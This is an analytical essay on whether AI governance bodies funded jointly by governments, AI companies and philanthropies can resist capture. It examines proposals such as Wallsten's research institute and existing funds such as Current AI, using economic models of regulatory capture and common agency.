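# AI Governance Institutions Funded by Government, Industry and Philanthropy, and Whether They Can Resist Capture

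## What these institutions are and what capture means

AI governance institutions are permanent bodies, separate from the AI companies, that study frontier AI, fund research on it, write rules for it or vet the people who test it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the companies that build them. Several proposals from 2026 would give such bodies mixed funding, meaning money from at least two of government, industry and philanthropy. This is meant to prevent any single funder from buying the body, closing it or steering it into harmless work.

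In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026), an economist at a Washington think tank, proposes a research institute with fourteen resident scholars. Among other things, it would publish a yearly assessment of whether AI companies' safety frameworks, their published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, constrain what the companies do. Two or three AI companies and one or two foundations would provide the initial funding, and the first year would cost $3–5 million.

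Suppose one company has given half of that. The scholars finish their first assessment and conclude that the company's framework does not bind it, because the chief executive can overrule any safety decision. (Wallsten cites a 2025 analysis by Coggins and colleagues that found such a power in OpenAI's framework.) The company makes no threat, but it asks for a meeting, and its next grant is due in the spring.

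The director can publish the report and perhaps lose half the budget. Or the institution can send the report back for another round of review, cut the paragraph on the chief executive, or study something easier to measure next year. Wallsten's design would eventually replace such grants with an endowment, a sum that donors cannot take back and whose income pays for the work, but the director may well face an awkward finding before then. Can any arrangement of money, appointments and powers let the director publish such findings routinely, both this year and in thirty years?

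### Four kinds of body, three kinds of funder

The answer depends partly on what the body does. Wallsten's institute has no power over anyone. It offers "analysis, not authority" and would not need access to the companies' models. A funder can only get a research institute to write a more favorable report or choose different questions.

A grant-making fund pays other people to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for instance, calls on philanthropists, governments and AI companies to invest in a portfolio of research that would make much deeper audits of AI companies technically possible. Pressure on a fund is harder to spot than pressure on an institute, because it works by keeping projects from being funded. If an institute softens a report, people can compare the final version with an earlier draft, but a project that was never funded leaves no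 draft to check.

A standards authority writes rules for companies and may enforce them. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies plan to set one up, modeled on FINRA, a private body that US brokerage firms fund and that polices them under a federal agency's oversight. Companies have much more to gain from capturing this kind of institution, because the wording of a rule can delay a company's product or keep its competitor out of the market.

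Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models or audit safety practices, and an accreditor decides which of them qualify. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from the government. Their model is the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. An AI company with influence over the accreditor would have little need to pressure evaluators, because lenient ones would keep their accreditation and the company could hire one of them.

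Governments give an institution legitimacy and can back it with legal force, for example by requiring companies to open their records, which no foundation can do. But a government may also want the institution to scrutinize foreign developers more closely than domestic ones. For roughly this reason, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an international body to watch for AI systems slipping out of human control, favors pooled contributions from many governments over a grant from one.

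The same proposal would make foundations the main funders, because they can plan beyond the next election and represent no national interest. It also describes the drawbacks. Foundations answer to no electorate, and they can drop a cause faster than voters can change a government. Donors who care about AI safety also hold particular views on what the danger is and when it will come, and those views could determine what the body looks for.

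Companies provide money and things that are hard to buy, such as access to models, computing power and technical staff on loan. They do not always want leniency in return. Wallsten points out that they share an interest in credible outside analysis, because they all suffer if a preventable failure leads to regulatory overreaction or makes the public lose confidence in the technology. But each company would presumably prefer that any damaging findings be about other companies.

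A donor list can also make funding look more mixed than it is, since a company and a foundation listed as separate donors may represent the same interest. *Signals in the Noise* warns that when company money passes through intermediary foundations or donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes), the body that receives it is just as dependent on the company. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a related complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that a set of independence guidelines for AI evaluators lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

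### What counts as capture

The usual word for what might happen to the institute is capture, which people use loosely. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He began with the state's power to compel, which firms lack. Firms can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, weaken substitutes for their products, and fix prices. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also ran a regression on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railway hauls were so long that trucks barely competed with trains.

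Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He also allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. But "as a rule" is still a strong claim, and a fiftieth-anniversary essay in the online magazine ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

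The method of inference that came with the slogan is a bigger problem than the slogan itself. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object to the habit, which they trace to Stigler, of inferring a policy's purpose from its effects and concluding that whoever gained from it arranged it. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so this method will almost always find capture. Applied to the institute, it would make every favourable assessment evidence of capture, even when the company had earned it.

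Carpenter and Moss's own definition is much narrower. Capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly" turned away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore be able to supply:

- a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the body ought to have done that is specific enough for a critic to show it wrong;
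- a shift in the body's decisions away from that and towards the special interest;
- action by the interest, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

For the institute, the evidence might be the referees' verdict on the original draft, a published version that differs from that draft in the company's favour, and a record of what the company asked for in between. One softened report would not be enough, because the definition requires a pattern. Carpenter and Moss admit that this strict standard may lead them to miss real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest of any American agency to meeting it, and even there they find intent and action hard to prove.

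Influence alone is not capture, and some influence does good. A company that gets a factual error in the draft corrected has influenced the institute and improved the report. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) accept that industry participation is an important part of policymaking, though they also catalogue the ways it can lead to capture.

Whether an institution counts as captured can depend on the standard of proof, as a current dispute shows. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the donors and former employers behind the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent testing of AI. One member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In a follow-up, Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured". Such ties establish motive and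 opportunity. Carpenter and Moss compare this kind of evidence to a bitter quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which should interest investigators but is not enough to convict the son. To show capture, a critic would need to find evaluations that were more favourable than the test results warranted, and some sign that a funder or company had caused this.

But someone designing a new institution should not wait for that kind of proof. Pressure is easy to hide and sometimes unnecessary. The director in the example might cut the paragraph about the chief executive without a word from the company, because the grant is due. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition this is not capture, since the company did nothing, yet the public gets the same bad report. It seems reasonable to require the full standard of proof before declaring an existing body captured, but only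 a plausible route to capture when deciding whether a new one needs a safeguard.

### Which way, how badly and by whom

Stigler worried about industries that acquire regulation and use it against their rivals. Carpenter and Moss add the opposite case, corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Both concerns arise in AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, follows Stigler and expects laws written specially for new technologies to entrench the largest companies, because those companies will help shape them. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried mainly about capture that leaves the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals at the expense of others. These predictions are partly compatible, because the risk depends on what an institution controls. A standards authority or an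 accreditor controls who may enter a market, so firms could capture it either to keep rivals out or to weaken the rules. A research institute has no such control, so the risk it faces is corrosive capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak when special interests have reduced the public benefit but some remains. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. An institute that softens its criticism of one donor but reports accurately on six other companies is only weakly captured, so it is worth repairing rather than closing.

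The captor does not have to be the industry either. Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" as shorthand, and note that labour unions or activists could capture a regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that AI threatens the economic interests of universities, health care, finance, lawyers and the media, so each has a reason to want influence over an AI regulator; it adds that capture need not involve corruption. When an institution has mixed funding, its funders can be captors too. A foundation might renew its grant only while the institute studies the one catastrophe the foundation believes in, or a government might renew only while the institute leaves the national champion alone. For these institutions, then, capture is best understood as the lasting redirection of their decisions from their founding public purpose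 towards the interests of those they oversee or depend on.

Governments complicate this a little, because an elected government has some claim to say what the public interest is. In June 2025 the US administration renamed its AI Safety Institute and, according to Wallsten, changed its mission from safety to deregulation. Carpenter and Moss doubt that deregulation that voters have approved will often meet their definition of capture, and voters can at least punish an open change to a government's own agency. Neither defense applies to a quiet condition on a grant to an independent body.

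### Other ways to fail

A director who publishes may instead see the institution abolished. In April 2024, Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute, an influential centre for research on AI and other long-term risks. According to Wallsten, the centre did not fit the way the university governed itself, because it had outside funding and a larger public profile than its host department. He does not blame poor work or a lack of money. The centre was closed without anyone having turned its research to their own ends.

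Mandate drift is a gradual move from the question a body was founded to answer to easier or safer ones. Unlike capture, it needs no outside pressure. Wallsten's examples are the national AI safety institutes, which test models because tests yield measurable results, and the Oversight Board that Facebook's parent company set up, which reviews individual decisions about posts because those are concrete. Drift and capture can look identical from the outside. If an institute replaces its yearly assessment with a survey of best practice, an observer has to find out whether the staff grew tired of the work or a donor made clear that the assessment was unwelcome.

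A body can also keep its purpose and independence but have no influence. Wallsten proposes that the founders should revise or abandon the design if, after five years, nobody can point to one decision by a government, regulator or company that drew on the research. He wants outsiders with no stake in the institute's survival to judge this, because any organisation will find reasons to think its own work matters.

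Longevity doesn't show that an institution has resisted capture, because a captured institution can last for decades. Once regulators, insurers and procurement offices rely on an institution's output in their own routines, replacing it becomes expensive for them. Wallsten warns that this reliance can also push the institution towards visible, low-impact work that keeps its overseers content. A usefully durable institution is therefore one that can survive for decades and keep its original purpose.

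Capture may even help a body to survive. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised the railways. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the older it grew, the more it would see things the railways' way. The wise course, he advised, was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Carpenter and Moss, who reprint the letter, add that generations of scholars have made too much of it. The letter records what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected, and testing his prediction requires looking at how the Commission ruled.

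## The proposals: who would pay, appoint and decide

Wallsten models his proposed institute on the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that became an independent non-profit in 1948 and did much of the early thinking about nuclear war. At the time, the United States had nuclear weapons but no settled idea of how to think about them. Over roughly fifteen years, RAND's researchers and their associates developed concepts such as deterrence and second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack). Wallsten argues that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty rested on this work. He admits that RAND's faith in rational behaviour also led to catastrophic miscalculations, most notably in Vietnam, and that nobody can know whether the concepts would have emerged without RAND.

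He thinks AI governance has no such vocabulary. Different communities use "AI safety" for research on making models pursue their intended goals, for tests of dangerous capabilities, for reliability engineering and for the design of institutions, so people at summits misunderstand one another. The institute would try to develop a shared vocabulary. It would also study whether partial verification could support a partial agreement between countries, and when a safety rule makes things worse. Besides the yearly assessment of companies' safety frameworks, it would maintain formal models of competition between AI developers, write scenario analyses for legislators and investigate governance failures. It would be free to conclude that some risks are not worth governing.

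Ten of the fourteen resident scholars would be senior and four would be postdoctoral researchers. Another twenty to thirty people a year would visit for three to six months, so professors could contribute without giving up tenure. Wallsten puts the annual cost at $11.62 million once the institute reaches full size, in about its fifth year. Research accounts for $4.8 million, and much of the rest goes to administration, facilities, travel and a reserve for late donations. Computing and data get $300,000, less than the director's pay of $500,000.

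The computing budget can be that small because the institute would not test models. Wallsten argues that it doesn't need to, just as the strategists of the 1950s didn't need enriched uranium to develop deterrence theory. He also argues that testing would expose the institute to capture, because a body that needs access to a company's models has to stay on good terms with the company. This seems right, since a company cannot punish the institute by withdrawing access it never provided.

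But it also means that the institute would see little beyond what companies choose to publish. Wallsten wants the yearly assessment to establish whether safety frameworks "actually constrain behavior", and the institute could establish only part of that from public documents. For example, it could read in a framework that the chief executive can overrule a safety decision, but it probably couldn't find out whether the chief executive has ever done so.

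Two further features are supposed to keep the scholars independent. They would choose their own research topics, with no programme directors above them, so a donor could not redirect the whole agenda by persuading one manager. They would also work far from Washington and Brussels, because Wallsten thinks distance separates researchers from power in a way that conflict-of-interest policies alone cannot. The evidence for distance is weak. Wallsten points out that RAND started in Santa Monica, but that location evidently did not protect it, since he also cites a history in which federal funding and the revolving door between RAND and government later degraded its work.

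### The board and the first donors

In a footnote, Wallsten proposes that donors get no board seats, no veto and no right to claw back their money. Trustees would have staggered appointments, so that nobody could replace the whole board at once, and the rules on conflicts of interest would be public.

These rules are stricter than those of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. This stops the companies from outvoting everyone else, but the board can do little that the companies all oppose. Wallsten calls the Partnership "a very well-funded conversation" and says this is because it depends on the goodwill of the companies it is meant to scrutinise.

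Wallsten's rules don't cover who chooses the first trustees. The founding donors would pay to establish the board, which would hire the director. If the donors pick the trustees and the trustees pick their own successors, staggered terms will preserve the donors' choice for a long time. Wallsten is aware of the general problem. He cites 1987 work by the economist Roger Noll and the political scientists McCubbins and Weingast on how politicians control agencies through their design, and he concludes that founders have the most influence at the moment of creation. A nominating committee that the donors don't control would be an obvious remedy, but he doesn't propose one.

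The timing of the funding is a more serious weakness. Wallsten would campaign for an endowment during the first two years of research, using the early results to show prospective donors what the institute can do. He suggests $250 million, at least fifty times the first-year budget, and thinks the frontier AI companies are best placed to give it. The institute would therefore publish its first judgements of these companies while asking them to fund its endowment. A ban on vetoes and clawbacks would not help, because a company that disliked the first report could decline to give.

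Wallsten writes that an endowment "severs the connection between funder and institution from day one". That is true once the endowment arrives, but his budget allows for the possibility that it never will. In an appendix, he describes the institute relying on annual revenue even at full size, and recommends a mixture of foundation grants, government research grants, membership fees from companies and public agencies, and income from a smaller endowment. This is a sensible hedge, but it describes a different institution from the one in his main argument, because several of its funders could withdraw in any year.

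The endowment also complicates Wallsten's five-year test. If nobody can point to a single decision that drew on the research by then, the founders are supposed to revise or abandon the design. But once donors have given up all control over the money, it is unclear who could make the trustees close a failing institute. He budgets for outside reviewers to apply the test but doesn't give them the power to close the institute. The founders could write that power into the trust at the start.

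The institute could also pass the test easily if a company adopted one harmless recommendation about its own governance, since that would count as evidence that the institute matters. The company would then have some influence over the institute, even though the institute no longer needs its money.

### An interim institution and a public-private partnership

Wallsten would have companies and foundations provide the initial funding and would keep the institute outside government. In *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, Harris and Deb (2024) propose starting with money from philanthropists alone and hope the institution will eventually join the United Nations. They ask one or more donors for a gift in the tens of millions of dollars, which would keep 50 to 60 experts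 working together in one place for three years. After that, or sooner, the institution and its assets could pass to the UN.

The argument for this route is speed, because foundations can commit money without waiting for governments to agree. UN officials told Harris and Deb that they intended to have a full UN office for AI by the end of 2025. The two thought this far too slow, because each day of delay made things worse. The experts would help any legislature working on an AI law, prototype a global licensing standard for AI systems and coordinate the many bodies that write technical standards. They would also keep a record of their own failures for whatever institution replaced them.

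The budget looks tight for all this. Employing 50 to 60 experts would cost roughly $67–80 million over three years, excluding support staff, at Wallsten's figure of about $450,000 a year per permanent employee. Harris and Deb also want to build a global pool of computing power for researchers, which could easily cost more than the experts.

Their main precedent is the $1 billion that Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pledged to the UN in 1997, while the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. A UN fund, whose advisory board the Deputy Secretary-General chairs, and a joint committee of the UN and Turner's foundation govern how the UN uses the money, so the foundation does not control the spending alone. Harris and Deb suggest studying this arrangement, and it is a good one. But it worked when the UN already had member states, officials and rules of its own. The interim institution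 would have nobody to stand up to its donor until the UN took it over.

They also cite the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–2019, second only to the US government's $893 million. They offer this as an example of philanthropy adding to an institution's capacity. It is equally an example of a public body that would struggle to offend one foundation. Harris and Deb do say that philanthropic wealth is "never apolitical" and that checks on funders will be critical, but they do not specify the checks. (Deb is a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on technology policy.)

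The three-year limit gives some protection, because a donor would not have decades to wear down the institution's independence. But it does little to stop the donor from influencing who gets hired at the beginning. Although the institution would have no legal power, its staff would draft rules that governments might copy into law, so a donor with a strong view of AI risk could still gain a lot from influencing it.

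The UN set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, after Harris and Deb wrote. Wallsten notes that the panel assesses existing research and does not produce new frameworks. It also doesn't draft laws for legislatures. So most of the work Harris and Deb had in mind remains undone, though a donor might now prefer to support the UN's own efforts.

In both of these plans, AI companies are either donors or absent. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an institution that would pay them. The Frontier AI Collaborative, one of four possible international bodies in the paper, would use pooled money from member states and development programmes to buy access to advanced AI from frontier companies or to fund new systems. It would then provide this technology to countries that the market serves badly, for example because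 commercial models handle their languages poorly. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, a public-private partnership that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries.

Ho and colleagues also suggest that countries might accept stricter rules on AI, or limits on its military use, in exchange for access to the Collaborative's technology. This would give the Collaborative real power, because it could decide which countries get access. Ho and colleagues think it may have to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

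The main danger here is that the Collaborative would depend on its suppliers, which rules against donor control would not address. Very few companies sell frontier AI, and they would have an interest in high prices, narrow access and long contracts. They might also want the Collaborative to lobby its member states against rules that would raise the cost of the product. Ho and colleagues do not say who would sit on the board or negotiate the contracts, although those choices would matter more than the list of funders. Three of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, and another was an independent contractor for OpenAI.

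Ho and colleagues raise different doubts about the Collaborative. Poor countries lack infrastructure and trained people as well as access, so the money might do more good in ordinary development programmes. The most useful systems are also general-purpose, so giving many countries access to them could spread dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Collaborative could strike the right balance between widening access and limiting this risk.

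### Bodies that already run on mixed funding

Current AI is the largest existing body funded by governments, companies and foundations, and its purpose resembles the Collaborative's. The non-profit makes grants for open data, tools and computing infrastructure, and aims to create a free public alternative to commercial AI. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*, the partners launched it with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) lists its main philanthropic backers as the MacArthur, Ford and Patrick J. McGovern foundations and the AI Collaborative, an initiative of Omidyar Network.

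Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports that France put in €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total, and that Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce also contributed. By July 2026 commitments had passed $400 million, so the total had apparently grown little in the seventeen months since the launch. Current AI had only just begun to spend. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May 2025 and was still looking for its first chief executive in July. Some of the delay is probably normal for a new organisation, but a body that needs several kinds of funder to agree may also start slowly.

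Ayah Bdeir, who now runs Current AI, told an interviewer that its backers are "not investors, they're funders". That addresses the worry that they want a financial return, but they may want other things. When President Macron announced France's support, he said that Current AI would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". In its launch press release, Current AI also thanked several technology executives for their expertise, including the head of Mistral, the leading French AI company. None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, but a critic could watch whether French and European companies receive more of the grants than the quality of their projects would justify.

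The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. The project offers researchers grants of up to £1 million, and some also get computing power. The institute had changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" five months before the launch, which Wallsten takes as a sign of a narrower scope. He has a point that a government can easily redirect its own agency, but the Alignment Project suggests that this one kept much of its original purpose.

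The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors including the McGovern and Packard foundations, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund pays independent researchers to develop ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. At the launch, a separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered the grants, advised by a committee that included outside experts and people from AI companies. An outside administrator makes it harder for a company to block a particular grant, but the administrator still works for whoever hired it.

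Several funders support more than one of these bodies. The McGovern Foundation and Google support both Current AI and the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic supports the fund and the Alignment Project, as do Eric Schmidt and the philanthropy he co-founded. Each body has a varied list of funders, but a researcher who has offended one funder may find that it also supports the next grant programme.

| Body | Funders | Who appoints or runs it | Powers | Protection against capture |
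|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallsten's institute (proposal) | AI companies and foundations at first; later an endowment or several annual sources | Trustees hire the director; no rule for choosing the first trustees | Publishes research | No donor seats, vetoes or clawbacks; staggered terms; public conflict rules; no need for model access |
| Interim institution of Harris and Deb (proposal) | One or more philanthropists | Left open | Advises governments and drafts model rules | Three-year term, then possible UN ownership |
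| Frontier AI Collaborative of Ho and colleagues (proposal) | Member states and development programmes; companies act as suppliers | Left open | Buys or develops AI and controls access to it | Clear mandate; no rules on suppliers |
| Current AI (active) | France, foundations, Google DeepMind, Salesforce | Interim committee in 2025, now a chief executive | Makes grants | Several kinds of funder; no financial return for them |
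| Alignment Project (active) | UK and Canadian public bodies, philanthropies, Amazon, Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Makes grants and provides computing power | Public agency in charge; several co-funders |
| AI Safety Fund (active) | Frontier AI companies and philanthropic donors | Frontier Model Forum; outside administrator at launch | Makes grants | Outside experts on the advisory committee |

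The three active bodies are weak evidence for Wallsten's plan. They show that governments, companies and foundations will fund the same body, sometimes on a large scale. But the money pays for tools and technical research, and none of the three has the job of publishing a yearly verdict on the companies that fund it. Companies may give much less to a body that does.

Nobody seems to have taken up Wallsten's proposal so far. In a follow-up column, *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, he calls his institute an investment "nobody is making". Some company leaders would prefer a different kind of institution. Lawfare notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for a US-led, industry-funded standards body.

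### Wallsten's case against himself

Wallsten devotes part of his paper to reasons he might be wrong, some of which are objections to governing AI at all. Heavy rules can protect large companies from new competitors, and controlling AI might require controlling so much ordinary computing that no free country would accept it. He answers that the institute would investigate these questions and might agree with the sceptics. That is fair, but an institute for AI governance has an interest in finding that AI governance is important.

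A more practical objection is that existing institutions could do the job. Some scholars would adapt the international bodies that certify aviation and shipping, and others think arms-control methods could work because AI depends on chips and data centres that inspectors can find. Wallsten replies that nobody understands the strategic dynamics of AI well enough to know which model to adapt, though he admits this is contestable. His reply is a good argument for more research, but an existing research group could do it.

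Wallsten answers this version of the objection by saying that the existing groups work on fragments of the problem and rely on short grants. GovAI, a British research centre, illustrates another problem he raises, dependence on a single donor. According to its *Conflict of Interest* page, most of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. Yet a donor could fix short grants and concentrated funding by endowing GovAI, and would also get an experienced staff. Wallsten would have to show that GovAI's governance or research agenda could not change enough, which he doesn't really try to do.

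He is more convincing about government bodies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the US Commerce Department sponsor a new research centre to supplement its existing AI office. The centre would study AI and its security risks, but also promote the adoption of American AI products abroad. That mandate would put it in an awkward position if it found that an American company's safety framework was worthless.

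The existing groups also have a time advantage. Wallsten cites a 2025 model by the economist Steven Callander in which policymakers race to learn enough to regulate a new industry before it becomes powerful enough to shape the rules. Under Wallsten's schedule, his institute would take four or five years to reach full size, and RAND took about fifteen to produce its vocabulary. If Callander is right, the AI industry could be powerful enough to shape the rules by then.

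Another objection is that many bodies would be better than one. Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that several institutions should each handle a part of AI governance and coordinate through peer review and mutual recognition. Wallsten replies that these institutions would still need common concepts and evidence, which his institute would supply. This answers Klein and Patrick, who were writing about governing bodies, but it doesn't explain why there should be only one research institute. Wallsten's reasons for having only one are that qualified people are scarce and that, historically, nuclear strategy came mainly from one institution.

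The shortage is real, but the history is more complicated. Thomas Schelling, whose work Wallsten relies on heavily, spent most of those years as a professor at Yale and Harvard and only about one of them at RAND. Wallsten also does not consider how having a single institute would affect the risk of capture. If two institutes with different donors assess the same safety frameworks, readers can compare the reports and notice a softened paragraph in one of them, which they could not do with a single institute. Two institutes of seven scholars might well produce less theory than one of fourteen, but that loss seems worth accepting for the yearly assessment. The comparison would help only if the donors really were different, which is harder to arrange because today's funders overlap.

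The objection Wallsten seems to find hardest is that AI governance may not be a well-defined problem. Nuclear strategists knew which catastrophe they wanted to prevent, but AI's risks are diffuse and mixed up with large benefits, and society may have to deal with them piecemeal, as it did with the internet. He replies that going without an institute the world needs could do far more harm than wasting about $12 million a year on an unnecessary one.

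This argument is reasonable, but it would justify almost any cheap institute on a subject that might prove important. It also leaves out a third outcome, in which the institute is captured. Regulators and the public would then trust assessments that protect a donor, and the damage could be much larger than the institute's budget. Capture is also harder to detect when the problem is ill-defined. Carpenter and Moss require anyone who alleges capture to say what the body should have done, and critics will have trouble doing that if the founders cannot say what the institute is for. This matters least for the yearly assessment, which addresses a fairly definite question about a known set of companies. A cautious donor could fund the assessment first and leave the search for a new strategic vocabulary until later.

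## Whether several funders keep one another in check

If one company pays half the budget of Wallsten's institute, the director has to consider that company's reaction before publishing anything. If a company, a foundation and a government each pay a third, the institute will survive the loss of any one of them, so the director can presumably risk displeasing one funder at a time. Economists have studied versions of this problem since the 1980s, and their results only partly support the hope that several funders will keep one another in check.

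### The price of an honest report

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published in a journal in 1991) models a firm, a legislature and a regulatory agency. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The legislature pays the firm and wants to pay as little as it can, but it cannot see the costs. The agency sometimes discovers them. It can hide its evidence from the legislature but cannot invent any, so the only favour it can sell is to keep quiet about what it found.

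A low-cost firm gains when the agency stays silent about its costs, because a legislature that doesn't know they are low will overpay. The firm can share this gain, R, with the agency through a bribe or, more commonly, through the hope of a future job or a promise not to criticise the agency in public. These favours are worth less to the agency than they cost the firm, because a bribe can land both sides in court and an official would usually prefer cash to a dinner of the same price. A favour worth 1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ, where λ is the loss.

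The firm can then give the agency a benefit that the agency values at up to R/(1+λ) without losing money. The agency will report truthfully only if the legislature pays it at least that much more for producing the evidence than for claiming to have found nothing.

Suppose R is 10 and λ is 0.25. The reward for honesty must be at least 10/1.25, which is 8. If the legislature offers only 7, the firm can offer favours worth 7.5, which cost it 9.375, and both the firm and the agency are better off. At 8, the firm would have to spend its entire gain to match the legislature.

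A designer could raise the reward or make favours more wasteful, but Laffont and Tirole's main result is about reducing R. In their model, the legislature gives the firm a contract closer to reimbursement of its costs, so the firm gains less by hiding information. This also makes the firm less efficient, so the threat of collusion causes a loss even if no favour is exchanged. For an AI institute, R depends on what follows from a bad assessment. If a regulator blocks a product whenever the institute criticises a safety framework, the company will offer a lot for silence. It will offer much less if the regulator treats the assessment as one piece of evidence among several.

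When λ is applied to donors, an ordinary grant is a more efficient way to buy silence than a bribe. Bribes lose value partly because they are illegal, but a grant is legal, and the institute can spend every dollar of it. λ is therefore close to zero, and the necessary reward is close to the full 10.

Laffont and Tirole also assume a public-spirited Congress that pays for honesty, which they admit is an oversimplification. An institute has no equivalent of that Congress. Its reward for honesty is mainly its reputation, plus whatever its other funders will pay for it.

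All of this is theory and doesn't estimate how often capture happens. In *A Theory of Soft Capture*, Gautier and Agrell call the empirical evidence for capture through bribery and the revolving door between regulators and industry "scarce and inconclusive". They think firms are more likely to influence regulators through the information they supply. The formula is still useful for working out where an institution would be vulnerable.

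### When a second interest makes things worse

Laffont and Tirole test whether a second interest group cancels out the first. They suppose that the firm's production pollutes the surrounding area and that local residents can also do the agency favours.

If the agency finds that costs are low, the firm wants silence so that it can be overpaid. If the agency finds that costs are high, it is the residents who want silence. A legislature that doesn't know the costs will weaken the firm's incentives to limit overpayment, and the firm will then produce less and pollute less. The legislature now has to pay for honesty in both cases. Laffont and Tirole call the firm and the residents "objective accomplices", and in their model better-organised residents even raise the firm's profit. (This can reverse if the legislature is able to shut the firm down.)

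Something similar could happen at an institute. Suppose a company wants to remove a paragraph about its chief executive, and a foundation that has spent a decade warning of one catastrophe wants to remove a chapter that finds it unlikely. Even if the two funders disagree about almost everything, neither may care enough about the other's cut to object. The institute could then publish less than it would with either funder alone.

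A funder who wants everything published is more useful. In another version of Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm serves two groups of customers and knows which is cheaper to serve. Nobody can prove which group that is, so the firm can lie. The group that costs more to serve would like the firm to lie so that it gets the lower price, and the other group can pay the firm to tell the truth. Under some conditions, the legislature does best to allow that payment.

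This is the closest their theory comes to an argument for mixed funding. But it works only because the customers who pay for the truth already know what the truth is. A foundation would also have to know what the institute had found before it could reward the director for publishing it.

### Funders bidding over the same report

Economists call it common agency when several parties independently try to influence one decision-maker. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) assumes that the decision-maker cares only about the total reward offered, so one party can undo another's incentive by offering the opposite. It proves that the parties together pay the minimum needed to induce whatever the decision-maker ends up doing. Their lack of coordination can still lead to a worse choice, but only where hidden information would have prevented the ideal result even if they had cooperated.

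A companion paper, *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), considers parties who each name a payment for every action the decision-maker might take. If the offers correctly reflect how much each party prefers one action to another, the result is always efficient, meaning best for the bidders and the decision-maker taken together. This measure leaves out the interests of the public, which isn't bidding.

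Suppose the director has no preference between publishing a report in full and softening it. Softening is worth 10 to a company. Full publication is worth 6 to a foundation and 3 to a government. The company can outbid the other two combined, so the director softens the report. This outcome is efficient in Bernheim and Whinston's sense, even if the full report would have been worth 50 to everyone else.

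A second foundation that valued publication at 2 would reverse the outcome, while a second company that wanted the report softened would reinforce it. The outcome depends on how much the funders who want publication care about it, compared with those who don't, and not on how many funders there are.

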